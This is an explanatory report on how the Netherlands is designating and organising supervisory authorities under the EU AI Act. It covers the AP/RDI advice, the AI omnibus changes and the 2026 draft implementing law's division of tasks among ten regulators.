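# How the Netherlands is organising supervision of the EU AI Act

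## What supervision does the AI Act require the Netherlands to set up?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for developers and professional users of AI systems, with stricter requirements where the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is greater. Because it is an EU regulation, it applies directly in the Netherlands, and Dutch companies have to comply even if the Dutch parliament has not passed a law of its own. The Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, but a Dutch authority can enforce it only after a national law has designated that authority and given it powers.

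The Dutch government published a draft of that law on 20 April 2026. In a letter to parliament the same day, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), the junior minister responsible, accepted that the law would probably take effect later than the AI Act requires, but said the delay does not suspend anyone's obligations. Until the law takes effect, no Dutch authority has the power under the Act to take action against a company that breaches it in the Netherlands.

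### Four groups of rules

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as the untargeted scraping of facial images and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. These practices can occur in any sector, including sectors without their own regulator.

Most of the Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data management and risk management. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is through Annex III, which lists about thirty specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential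 services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The education uses include assessing students.

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, which follow the EU's standard framework for product rules. Section B covers fields such as aviation and rail, where the requirements take effect only when the European Commission works them into the rules for those products.

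The Act also imposes transparency duties. People must be able to know when they are talking to a chatbot, when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, and when an image is a deepfake. These duties also apply to systems that are not high-risk, so they cover many companies that no product inspectorate deals with.

The remaining rules are for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers can build into many different applications. The European Commission supervises these models itself, through its AI Office. Providers of the most advanced models have had obligations since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. National authorities still have to deal with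 these models because many high-risk systems are built on them. If a Dutch authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

### The roles a member state must fill

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. Both must work independently and impartially. The state must give them enough money and enough permanent staff who thoroughly understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. Every two years, it must report to the Commission on whether those resources are adequate.

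A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the AI Act and takes action against those that do not. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can demand documentation and data sets, order corrections and impose penalties, and anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to it. It supervises both providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally.

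The Act also requires a notifying authority. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body before they can go on the market. A body that wants to issue these certificates applies to the notifying authority, which assesses its competence, reports it to the Commission and monitors it from then on. Once it has been assessed and reported, the applicant is called a "notified body". In practice, a notified body is needed only for Annex I products and biometric systems. In the other seven areas of Annex III, providers may assess their own systems. Market surveillance matters more in those areas because no outsider has checked the system before its release.

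If a state designates several market surveillance authorities, it must choose one of them as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Each state must also identify the existing bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and publish a list of them. Article 77 gives these fundamental rights authorities extra rights to information. The Netherlands identified its authorities in autumn 2024, well before it settled any of the other roles.

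Finally, each state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where authorities help providers meet the Act's requirements while a system is still in development.

### Where the Act limits the choice

A recital in the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, allows member states to appoint any kind of public entity, but the European Commission's *Article 74* gives them much less choice for several groups of systems.

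For products under Section A of Annex I, the market surveillance authority is the one that already supervises the product, so the inspectorate that checks lifts also checks the AI in them. The financial supervisor is the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems that financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with their financial services. A state may depart from either rule in appropriate circumstances if it ensures coordination with the supervisors concerned, but the Dutch government sees no reason to do so.

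The rule for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes is stricter and has no such exception. A state must choose either its data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, set by the EU directive on data protection in policing. An ordinary inspectorate inside a ministry would struggle to meet them. Supervision must also not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so the courts are a special case in any national design.

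The Act does not prescribe who should supervise the prohibited practices, the transparency duties, or high-risk AI in education, employment, critical infrastructure and most essential services. A government could assign each field to the regulator that knows it, or all of them to one authority. Most of the Dutch discussion has been about this choice.

### What the AI omnibus changed

Under the original timetable, in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, the prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules on national authorities and penalties from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through what became known as the AI omnibus. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three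 days later. According to its recitals, deadlines were postponed because neither the technical standards nor the national arrangements for governance and certification were ready. Delays in member states, including the Netherlands, thus contributed to the postponement.

The new dates, from the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compare with the old ones as follows.

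| Rule or task | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 |
| National authorities and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with time until 2 December 2026 for older generative systems to mark their output |
| At least one regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
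| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new prohibitions concern AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

The postponement gives the future supervisors of high-risk systems more time to prepare, but the deadline for designating them passed in August 2025 and the omnibus did not move it. In mid-April 2026 the European Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional, and none for the Netherlands. The Commission can start an infringement procedure against a state that has missed the deadline. In practice, the gap in supervision affects the prohibitions and the transparency duties, which already apply to companies.

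Supervision of high-risk AI will begin gradually, even after December 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. This includes Dutch government bodies that bought such systems years earlier.

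The omnibus also moved some supervision from the member states to the EU's AI Office. The original Act already gave the AI Office a supervisory role where the same company had developed both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, now makes the AI Office exclusively competent for these systems, and also for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. For systems that share a developer with their model, there are exceptions for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

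The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, including its transparency duties. Dutch authorities still supervise a Dutch firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. They also supervise an employer that uses such a chatbot to rank applicants, because the AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only when they belong to the same company as the provider. The change probably takes a fair amount of transparency work away from national authorities, since the makers of the best-known chatbots generally use their own models.

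National authorities still have a role, though. If one suspects an infringement in an area the AI Office supervises, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must reply within four months on whether it will act. The request has to go through the country's single point of contact. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, and needs that authority's assistance when an investigation involves the data or AI systems of a public body.

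Two smaller amendments affect who does what at national level. Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Dutch plans of April 2026 predate this change and still treat machinery as a Section A product. Under the original text, fundamental rights authorities could request information directly from the company. They now obtain it through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary, so their access depends on that authority functioning.

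### The AP and the RDI

Dutch regulators already supervised some uses of AI before the Act. The consumer and competition authority, for example, can already intervene when a company uses algorithms to mislead consumers, and other regulators deal with AI in their own fields. The government therefore wanted to fit the new tasks into the existing system of supervision, and it asked two organisations to work out how, in consultation with the other supervisors.

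One was the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent Dutch data protection authority. The AP enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and can step in when an organisation processes personal data for or through an algorithm in an unlawful, unfair or opaque way. Since 2023 it has also been the coordinating algorithm supervisor. A separate directorate within the AP tracks the risks of algorithms across sectors and brings regulators together. The background to this role is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. It had selected applications for checks with a risk-scoring model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

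The other was the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, which is part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. It oversees telecom networks, including the algorithms that keep them stable and safe, and it is the market surveillance authority for radio equipment. That second role is product supervision, which means checking whether goods on the market meet EU requirements and acting against those that do not. The AI Act uses the same model and applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation to AI systems. The RDI therefore had experience with product supervision, while the AP had experience with fundamental rights and with algorithms in many sectors.

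The RDI also chaired the Working Group on AI supervision, in which Dutch supervisors discuss the subject. The government approached the RDI in that role and the AP as coordinating algorithm supervisor, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024). That letter, of 7 November 2024, was their third and final one, after interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024. The government has since adopted most of their recommendations.

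## What did the AP and the RDI advise in 2023 and 2024, and why?

The AP and the RDI signed the three letters after working out the advice in workshops with other Dutch supervisors. Twenty of them helped prepare the second letter, according to RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*. The Inspectieraad (the council of Dutch inspectorates) and a platform for digital regulators approved each letter before it went to the government. Their approval matters because the AP and the RDI recommended themselves for much of the new work. The inspectorates they passed over had agreed to this, although some may also not have wanted a new task without a budget.

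### November 2023: two options for Annex III

The AP and the RDI sent their first letter on 7 November 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, so they could only suggest a direction. They advised that existing market surveillance authorities should also supervise the AI in the products they already covered, because they knew their sectors. There were five such authorities: the food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA), the labour inspectorate (NLA), the environment and transport inspectorate (ILT), the health and youth care inspectorate (IGJ) and the RDI itself.

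Annex III was harder. Apart from critical infrastructure, most of its uses lay outside the remit of those five. Several touched on the work of other inspectorates, such as the one for education, but these had never been market surveillance authorities. The AP and the RDI saw two options, and the government could choose between them for each area separately:

- The nearest sector supervisor becomes the market surveillance authority. The education inspectorate, for example, would supervise AI that assesses students.
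- One broad authority becomes the market surveillance authority and draws on the sector supervisors' knowledge in its work.

The Netherlands would need a broad authority in either case, because some uses, such as deciding who has access to public services, had no obvious sector supervisor. The remaining question was how many of the other areas this authority should supervise.

The first letter also proposed a division of labour that the AP and the RDI kept in the later letters. The RDI would coordinate supervision of AI in products and build up technical expertise, while the AP would do the same for Annex III and fundamental rights. Neither would control the other supervisors, which would keep final responsibility for their own fields. The AP and the RDI postponed their advice on the prohibitions and the transparency duties, which they could not easily tie to a sector.

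### May 2024: why the AP should get most of Annex III

For the second letter, dated 16 May 2024, the supervisors reviewed each area in Annex III. They listed who was already involved and what each supervisor's goals, mandate and powers were. They concluded that appointing the sector supervisor made little sense in most areas.

One reason was the range of companies to supervise. The education inspectorate knows schools and the labour inspectorate knows employers, but market surveillance covers providers, importers, distributors and deployers. Much of it concerns providers, which may be software companies with no other connection to an inspectorate's sector. An education inspectorate with this task would have to investigate such companies and, if necessary, have their products taken off the market.

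The risks were also broader than any one inspectorate's field. Sector supervision protects some fundamental rights in some settings, while the AI Act covers equal treatment, privacy and legal protection together. For example, a recruitment system can both discriminate against applicants and misuse their data.

Finally, each inspectorate would need a wider mandate and its own AI specialists, which would be expensive. The AP and the RDI also thought the extra tasks would fit poorly with the inspectorates' purpose. The cost argument depends on how scarce AI specialists are, but the argument about the chain would apply even if every inspectorate could hire them, because the inspectorates would still have to become a different kind of supervisor.

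The AP was the preferred broad authority because its algorithm directorate already looked at risks across sectors, and because its GDPR work brought it into contact with both developers and users. In law enforcement, migration and justice, the AI Act pointed towards the data protection authority. Security Management's *Toezicht op gebruik van AI vraagt om geïntegreerde aanpak* (2024) reported that, when the final advice came out, the AP also argued that it had relevant knowledge wherever AI assesses people or makes decisions about them. The AP cited the European Data Protection Board in support, but that board consists of data protection authorities and is hardly neutral.

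The AP's expertise suits some parts of Annex III better than others. One listed use is AI that classifies emergency calls and dispatches ambulances or other services. The AP and the RDI acknowledged that such a system can endanger people's health as well as their rights. They still recommended the AP as supervisor, but said it should work closely with the IGJ and the justice and security inspectorate.

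The AP and the RDI made two exceptions. They recommended that the financial markets authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB) supervise credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance where these form part of financial services. The AI Act treats some of its requirements as met if a financial institution complies with existing financial rules, and they thought this would only work well if the same supervisor applied both sets of rules. For critical infrastructure, they recommended the RDI and the ILT, each covering the fields it already supervised.

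The AP would also supervise all the prohibited practices. Most of these are closely related to uses in Annex III. Emotion recognition, for example, is prohibited in some settings and high-risk in others, so it helps if one authority judges both. The case for the AP was weaker for manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring, where its work would overlap with that of the consumer and competition authority (ACM). The AP and the RDI argued that these practices also affect privacy, and that keeping the prohibitions together would be efficient. Their final advice made an exception for financial institutions, where the AFM would supervise the bans on manipulation and exploitation. They proposed no such role for the ACM, although it too already acts against companies that mislead consumers.

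### November 2024: products and transparency

In their final advice, the AP and the RDI kept these recommendations and addressed most of the questions left open. The five product supervisors would each learn enough about AI to judge its effects in their own field and could turn to the RDI for specialist help. The RDI would also supervise high-risk systems that span several product fields.

Existing boundaries between product supervisors did not always suit AI. For example, the NLA supervises machines for professional use, but if the AI in such a machine fails and makes food unsafe, the problem also concerns the NVWA. The AP and the RDI said it was not yet clear whether the NLA or the NVWA would then be responsible. Machinery has since moved to Section B of Annex I, but the AP and the RDI expected similar uncertainty for personal protective equipment, which the NLA and the NVWA also supervise.

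The AP and the RDI also wanted to coordinate the build-up of knowledge about general-purpose models. They pointed out that there are too many models for the AI Office to check and that it has limited powers over open-source ones. They thought national supervisors would often be the first to notice problems when companies build such models into their products.

The AP and the RDI considered dividing supervision of the transparency duties among the authorities for the various high-risk fields, but rejected the idea. Many of the systems covered by these duties, such as a municipality's chatbot, a program that summarises texts or a tool for making deepfakes, are not high-risk. Others can be used in several fields at once. Dividing supervision by field would therefore still require another authority for systems outside those fields, and companies would find it harder to know who supervised them.

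The transparency duties are also meant to keep people informed so that they are not deceived, whereas a provider of a high-risk system has to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Checking whether users are told they are talking to a chatbot takes little knowledge of the sector where it is used. Concentrating supervision therefore has fewer drawbacks for these duties than for the systems in Annex III, whose effects depend more on how people in a sector use them.

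The AP and the RDI recommended the AP for these duties too, partly because the rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are close to those of the GDPR. They also argued that the work would require regular contact with the AI Office, which has since taken over part of that work under the AI omnibus. For financial institutions, they again recommended the AFM and DNB.

The ACM and the media authority, the Commissariaat voor de Media, would keep their existing powers over related problems. The ACM enforces consumer law and supervises online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The media authority supervises broadcasters and video platforms, which must protect minors and act against incitement to hatred. A single deepfake could therefore concern the AP if its maker did not disclose that it was artificial, the ACM because of the platform's duties on disinformation, and the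 media authority if it was harmful to children. The AP and the RDI wanted the three regulators to decide together how to deal with such cases.

### What the sector supervisors would keep

Under the advice, the inspectorates for education, labour, justice and security, and taxes, benefits and customs would not become market surveillance authorities for the Annex III uses they know best. They would keep their existing tasks and powers, and could still act when an organisation's use of AI breaks the laws they enforce. The labour inspectorate would be the market surveillance authority for AI in lifts, but only a sector supervisor for AI in recruitment.

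After an incident, the supervisors would first have to work out where in the chain something had gone wrong. If the system did not meet the AI Act's requirements, the market surveillance authority could act against the provider. If a school or employer had failed in its responsibilities, the sector supervisor might be better placed to act. Both could be true at once, and the AP and the RDI wanted protocols for such cases so that organisations would not face duplicate requests for information or multiple separate measures.

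They also wanted the inspectorates to have a say in what the market surveillance authorities prioritise. The education inspectorate, for example, would tell the AP about problems it saw in schools, and the AP would share what it learned about the systems. Staff would be in regular contact, managers would meet, and supervisors would second employees to each other.

### The school example

The AP and the RDI illustrated the need for this cooperation with an example. Suppose nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk AI system to assess pupils' performance, and it turns out that the system does not meet the AI Act's requirements and may discriminate. The market surveillance authority, which would be the AP, can instruct the producer to recall and repair the system, and restrict its sale and use until that has happened.

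By supervising the product, the AP could deal with the problem in every school through one intervention against the producer. The education inspectorate could only address the schools that use the system, and it would have no power under the AI Act to make the producer repair it.

But the same intervention would leave nearly all secondary schools without the system they use to assess pupils. The AP may be able to establish that the system discriminates, while the education inspectorate is more likely to know how quickly schools can switch to another method and what effect a ban just before the exams would have. The AP and the RDI therefore wanted the inspectorate and the AP to coordinate, so that the intervention would deal with the risks without interrupting pupils' education.

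They did not say who should decide if the two disagreed. The AP would have the formal power to act against the producer, but both supervisors would remain independent. The proposed solution was a cooperation agreement in which supervisors promise to tell each other about planned interventions in good time and settle how they will handle disagreements. A drawback is that pupils may continue to receive discriminatory assessments while the supervisors consult each other.

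### Is concentration a good idea?

Aleid Wolfsen, then chairman of the AP, defended the choice in the RDI's summary of the second letter. He argued that companies often develop this kind of AI for more than one sector, so a single authority can keep an overview. He also argued that checking how a company has trained a system, or whether humans can control it, takes specialist knowledge that is more efficient to concentrate in one place. If a company sold similar assessment software to schools and employers, for example, two inspectorates could interpret the same requirement differently, a risk avoided if the AP alone interpreted it.

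The government largely accepted this reasoning. In Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), its letter to parliament of 20 April, it said it chose the AP because the inspectorates would otherwise need wider mandates and new expertise, and supervision would become more fragmented. It added two market surveillance authorities for the courts to the eight that the AP and the RDI had recommended, making ten.

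Some members of parliament questioned having ten supervisors. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions from the lower house, VVD members asked why the government wanted to spread supervision at all. CDA and JA21 members asked how it would prevent ten authorities from interpreting the rules differently. JA21 also asked which supervisor would take the lead when powers overlap, a question the school example leaves open.

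The main risk of concentrating supervision in the AP is that it will know too little about how people use AI in practice. For example, a test score is less dangerous when a teacher weighs it with other information than when it decides which pupils pass, and an education inspector is more likely to notice how the score is being used. The AP and the RDI recognised this risk and advised that the inspectorates share what they see.

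Even without the formal task, the inspectorates still need some AI expertise, so concentrating supervision saves less than it first appears. An inspector who visits a school, for example, has to recognise that a problem may lie in the AI system, and needs time to report it and discuss it with the AP. Members of the PRO party asked the government how supervisors with little experience of AI would acquire that knowledge, and what it would cost.

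Concentration also makes the system more dependent on the AP, which has never been a market surveillance authority. In the second letter, the AP and the RDI acknowledged that product supervision works differently from supervision under the GDPR. The AP wanted to organise the new task separately, and the government has since adopted that idea. The AP would also be both a market surveillance authority and a fundamental rights authority, so it would have to keep the two roles apart and would sometimes need information from another part of its own organisation.

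Existing sector supervisors can also disagree about how to divide a task. The AP and the RDI recommended that the AFM and DNB together supervise AI in finance, but said little about how they should divide the work. The draft law does divide it. In its *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026), an assessment of whether it could carry out the new tasks, the AFM was largely positive about the bill. However, it argued that the proposed division would hinder effective supervision and did not fully fit the Dutch "Twin Peaks" model, in which DNB supervises the soundness of financial institutions and the AFM supervises their conduct.

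### The conditions

The AP and the RDI wrote that supervisors could take on the new tasks only if they had enough money and staff, and that sector supervisors that would not become market surveillance authorities would need the same. The law gives those sector supervisors no new formal task, so they are easy to overlook in a budget, but the cooperation depends on them. The AP and the RDI could not yet say how much capacity the product supervisors would need. The product laws use different terms for companies than the AI Act does, so it was unclear how many companies each authority would have to supervise.

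They also asked for a legal basis for sharing information. The AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation contain rules on cooperation between market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities, but these rules mostly don't cover the education inspectorate and other sector supervisors. Without a provision in Dutch law, the AP might not be able to tell those supervisors about an ongoing investigation, or hear about one of theirs. The provision would have to protect personal data and trade secrets, and take account of the stricter limits on sharing data in financial supervision.

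Speed was most important for the prohibitions, which would apply before most of the AI Act. The AP needed time to prepare for a role it did not yet have. In the final advice, the AP and the RDI asked the government to prioritise three things: designating the market surveillance authorities, especially for the prohibitions; identifying the fundamental rights authorities in November 2024; and creating the legal basis for cooperation and information sharing. Apart from the list of fundamental rights authorities, all of this still depends on the implementing act.

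Funding is also unsettled. In 2024 the RDI and the AP's algorithm directorate together received €3.1 million from the Ministry of Economic Affairs to prepare for supervision, according to the government's answer to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2024). In its letter of April 2026 the government said that the new tasks might require extra money, but that supervisors might also have to set different priorities within their existing budgets. Relying on existing budgets would be difficult to reconcile with the advice, especially at the AP.

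Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the government plans to cut the AP's budget to €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and to €49.4 million in 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million. That figure covers all its work, including privacy complaints and data breaches, which it already struggles to handle on time. Even if the AP has overestimated its needs, a shrinking budget is a poor basis for making it responsible for most of Annex III, nearly all the prohibitions and most of the transparency duties.

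On 17 November 2026, three members of parliament tabled a motion, Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026). They noted that the government had not yet reserved money from 2028 onwards for the authorities to supervise AI, although the AI Act requires member states to give them adequate resources. They asked the government to find out what supervision would require and to report back before the 2027 spring budget memorandum.

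## Which authority would supervise which AI systems under the draft Dutch law?

The draft implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, provides for ten market surveillance authorities. The AP and the RDI recommended eight of them: themselves, the transport inspectorate ILT, the financial supervisors AFM and DNB, the product safety authority NVWA, the labour inspectorate NLA and the health inspectorate IGJ. The government added two for the courts. One is the procurator general at the Supreme Court, who heads the independent office that advises that court on its cases. The other is the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court.

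The table follows the consultation version of 20 April 2026. It leaves out machinery, which the AI omnibus has since moved to Section B of Annex I. Where the draft names a minister, the table lists the inspectorate that would do the supervising.

| Subject | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP, AFM and DNB |
| Transparency duties | AP and AFM |
| Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency calls, law enforcement, migration, elections | AP |
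| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT, depending on the field |
| Credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP elsewhere |
| AI that courts use in deciding cases | Procurator general; president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division |
| Toys, gas appliances, protective equipment for consumers | NVWA |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, protective equipment for professionals | NLA |
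| Recreational craft, cableways | ILT |
| Radio equipment | RDI |
| Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | IGJ |

Aleid Wolfsen, then chairman of the AP, welcomed the draft and said the government had adopted the advice almost in full, according to Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*. That is a fair description of most of the table, except for the courts, some of the work in finance, and AI that spans several kinds of product.

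For products, the government would amend the existing product laws, such as the Commodities Act for toys and lifts and the Telecommunications Act for radio equipment. The draft's main article on market surveillance does not cover products.

A drawback is that each of these laws covers only its own products. The AP and the RDI wanted the RDI to have the power to take on AI systems that fall under more than one product supervisor. The draft gives the RDI a coordinating task but no such power. If a company sold the same AI safety component for lifts and cableways, the NLA and the ILT would each supervise part of its use and would have to agree on an approach.

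### Why the draft names ministers

In a letter to parliament of 20 April, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate named the RDI as the single point of contact, and the RDI and the ILT as supervisors of critical infrastructure. The draft act instead names the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate and the Minister of Infrastructure and Water Management.

The two texts describe the same arrangement. The RDI and the ILT are parts of ministries, so Dutch law usually gives the powers to the minister, and the inspectorate's staff exercise them. Under Article 3.1 of the draft, a market surveillance authority appoints the people who carry out its supervision and announces the appointments in the *Staatscourant*, the government gazette. The minister would therefore appoint the RDI's staff. Dutch administrative law also lets a minister authorise officials to make formal decisions, such as an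 order to a company, in the minister's name.

The AP, the AFM and DNB are separate bodies, and the draft names them directly. It splits the IGJ's role between the inspector general, who would be the authority for checking medical devices, and the health minister, who would be the authority for enforcement.

This difference affects independence, because a minister who authorises officials to take decisions remains responsible for those decisions and can in principle give instructions. The AI Act requires all market surveillance authorities to be independent and impartial, but the RDI and the ILT depend more than the AP on ministers' restraint to meet that requirement.

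The two ministers still have to divide supervision of AI in critical infrastructure through a ministerial regulation, a set of detailed rules that does not need a vote in parliament. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) proposed that the ILT would usually cover road traffic and water supply, while the RDI would cover digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity. The ILT and RDI would settle borderline cases between themselves.

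### Four examples

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is one of the employment uses in Annex III, so the AP would supervise both the company and the employers that use the tool.

The AP would also be responsible if the employer were a bank. In *Uitvoeringswet AIV* (2026), its response to the consultation, the Dutch banking association (Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken) asked why the AFM and DNB would not supervise such tools at financial institutions, since they know the sector and the requirements are the same across Annex III. However, the AI Act gives financial supervisors a special position only for systems directly connected with financial services, and hiring staff is not a financial service. The association's proposal would spare banks an extra supervisor, but makers of recruitment software would then have customers under three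 different authorities.

For credit scoring, the supervisor would depend on the type of company using the system. DNB would check whether systems that banks use to score consumers applying for loans meet the high-risk requirements. The AFM would do the same for lenders it licenses, which include some mortgage and consumer lenders. The AP would supervise credit scoring by companies outside the financial sector, such as an energy supplier that scores new customers before deciding whether to ask for a deposit.

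A software firm that develops a scoring model and sells it to banks would probably also come under the AP, because the firm is not a financial institution. DNB would then supervise the banks' use of the model. The draft names all three authorities for credit scoring and leaves the division between them to a ministerial regulation. Changes in financial law can also move the boundary. The AFM expected to start supervising providers of short-term credit in November 2026, under the EU's revised consumer credit directive. Their scoring systems would then come under the AFM as well.

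A talking toy could involve several authorities. The NVWA would supervise the toy's AI if it is high-risk, which depends on whether EU toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy. The AP would check whether the manufacturer complies with the transparency duties, and would act if the toy manipulated children in a way the AI Act prohibits. A toy with a wireless connection is also radio equipment, which the RDI supervises. The NVWA is the obvious first contact for the manufacturer, but it could not deal with every problem.

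A municipality's chatbot that answers questions about passports or waste collection is normally not high-risk. The provider must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system, so the AP would usually approach the supplier rather than the municipality. If the supplier also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would be responsible instead under the omnibus. If the municipality used the system to assess who is entitled to benefits, the system would be high-risk, and the AP would also supervise how the municipality used it.

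### The courts

The AP and the RDI had recommended that the AP supervise all of Annex III's eighth area, justice and democratic processes. They noted that the consequences of judicial independence for this supervision needed further study. Under the draft, the AP would still supervise AI in democratic processes, such as AI meant to influence how people vote, but not AI at the courts. The procurator general would supervise AI at the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court and two specialised appeal tribunals. The president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division would supervise AI in that division.

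The GDPR provides a precedent for excluding the AP from supervision of the courts. It does not allow data protection authorities to supervise how courts process personal data when they decide cases, so the Netherlands already had other supervisors for that. The government wanted organisations to deal with supervisors they knew, and applied this to the courts too.

Both officials would partly supervise themselves, which is a weakness of this solution. Under the draft, the procurator general would supervise AI systems at the procurator general's own office, and the president of the division would supervise the division's systems.

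They would also have fewer powers than the other authorities. Article 2.5 excludes them from the chapter on inspections, orders and fines, and from the EU rules under which market surveillance authorities in different countries assist each other. They would keep the powers that other parts of the AI Act give them directly, such as access to a provider's documentation.

The draft adds a complaints procedure at the Supreme Court. Anyone who believes a court has breached the AI Act in its judicial work could ask the procurator general to have the Supreme Court investigate. The complaint could not concern the content of a judgment. The procurator general could refuse, for example if the complaint was clearly unfounded or came unreasonably late, and could also start a case without a complaint. The Supreme Court would then investigate and give a written decision with reasons. The same procedure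 would apply to complaints about the procurator general's own office, which seems to leave the procurator general to decide whether such a case goes ahead.

The article also appears to leave comparable AI in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, without a supervisor. The AI Act treats these systems as high-risk too, but the draft article covers only those of the courts and the procurator general's office.

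The arrangement for the courts does not cover lawyers either, so the AP would supervise them for most purposes. The Dutch bar association, NOvA, objected that the draft takes too little account of lawyers' independent position and asked for better coordination of AI supervision in the profession.

### The fundamental rights authorities

The same judicial officials appear on the government's list of fundamental rights authorities, the *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* (2024). The list dates from 19 November 2024, and the government marked it as provisional. It contains six authorities:

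- the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for fundamental rights in general;
- the AP, for data protection;
- the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division, and the boards of the Central Appeals Tribunal and the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, all for the work of the courts.

The AP and the RDI had recommended at least the first two. Under the draft, the Minister of the Interior would be responsible for keeping the list up to date.

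Three of the six (the AP, the procurator general and the president of the division) would also be market surveillance authorities. Requests for information now go through the market surveillance authority, so these three would sometimes have to send requests to themselves, and the Institute for Human Rights would in most cases depend on the AP.

### The AFM and DNB

The government's letter and its draft act divide supervision in the financial sector differently. Under the letter, the AP would supervise all the prohibitions, except that for financial institutions the AFM would supervise the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. Article 2.2 of the draft, however, lists DNB alongside the AP and the AFM for the whole chapter on prohibited practices. For transparency, the letter lists both the AFM and DNB for financial institutions, while the draft lists the AP and the AFM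 but not DNB. A chart attached to the letter, *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, lists the AFM and DNB together for both subjects.

The AFM's reading is closer to the draft than to the letter. The AFM assumed in its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), sent to the finance minister on 11 June, that it would be the only supervisor of the transparency duties at financial institutions. It would also supervise the bans on manipulation and exploitation at banks, insurers and pension funds. DNB would share responsibility for certain forms of profiling, risk assessment and crime prediction.

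The draft is a better guide than the letter because it is the text that would become law, although the government can still change it. The planned ministerial regulation may not be enough to restore the letter's division. The regulation can limit each authority to certain categories of companies, but Article 2.2 does not provide for limiting an authority to certain prohibitions.

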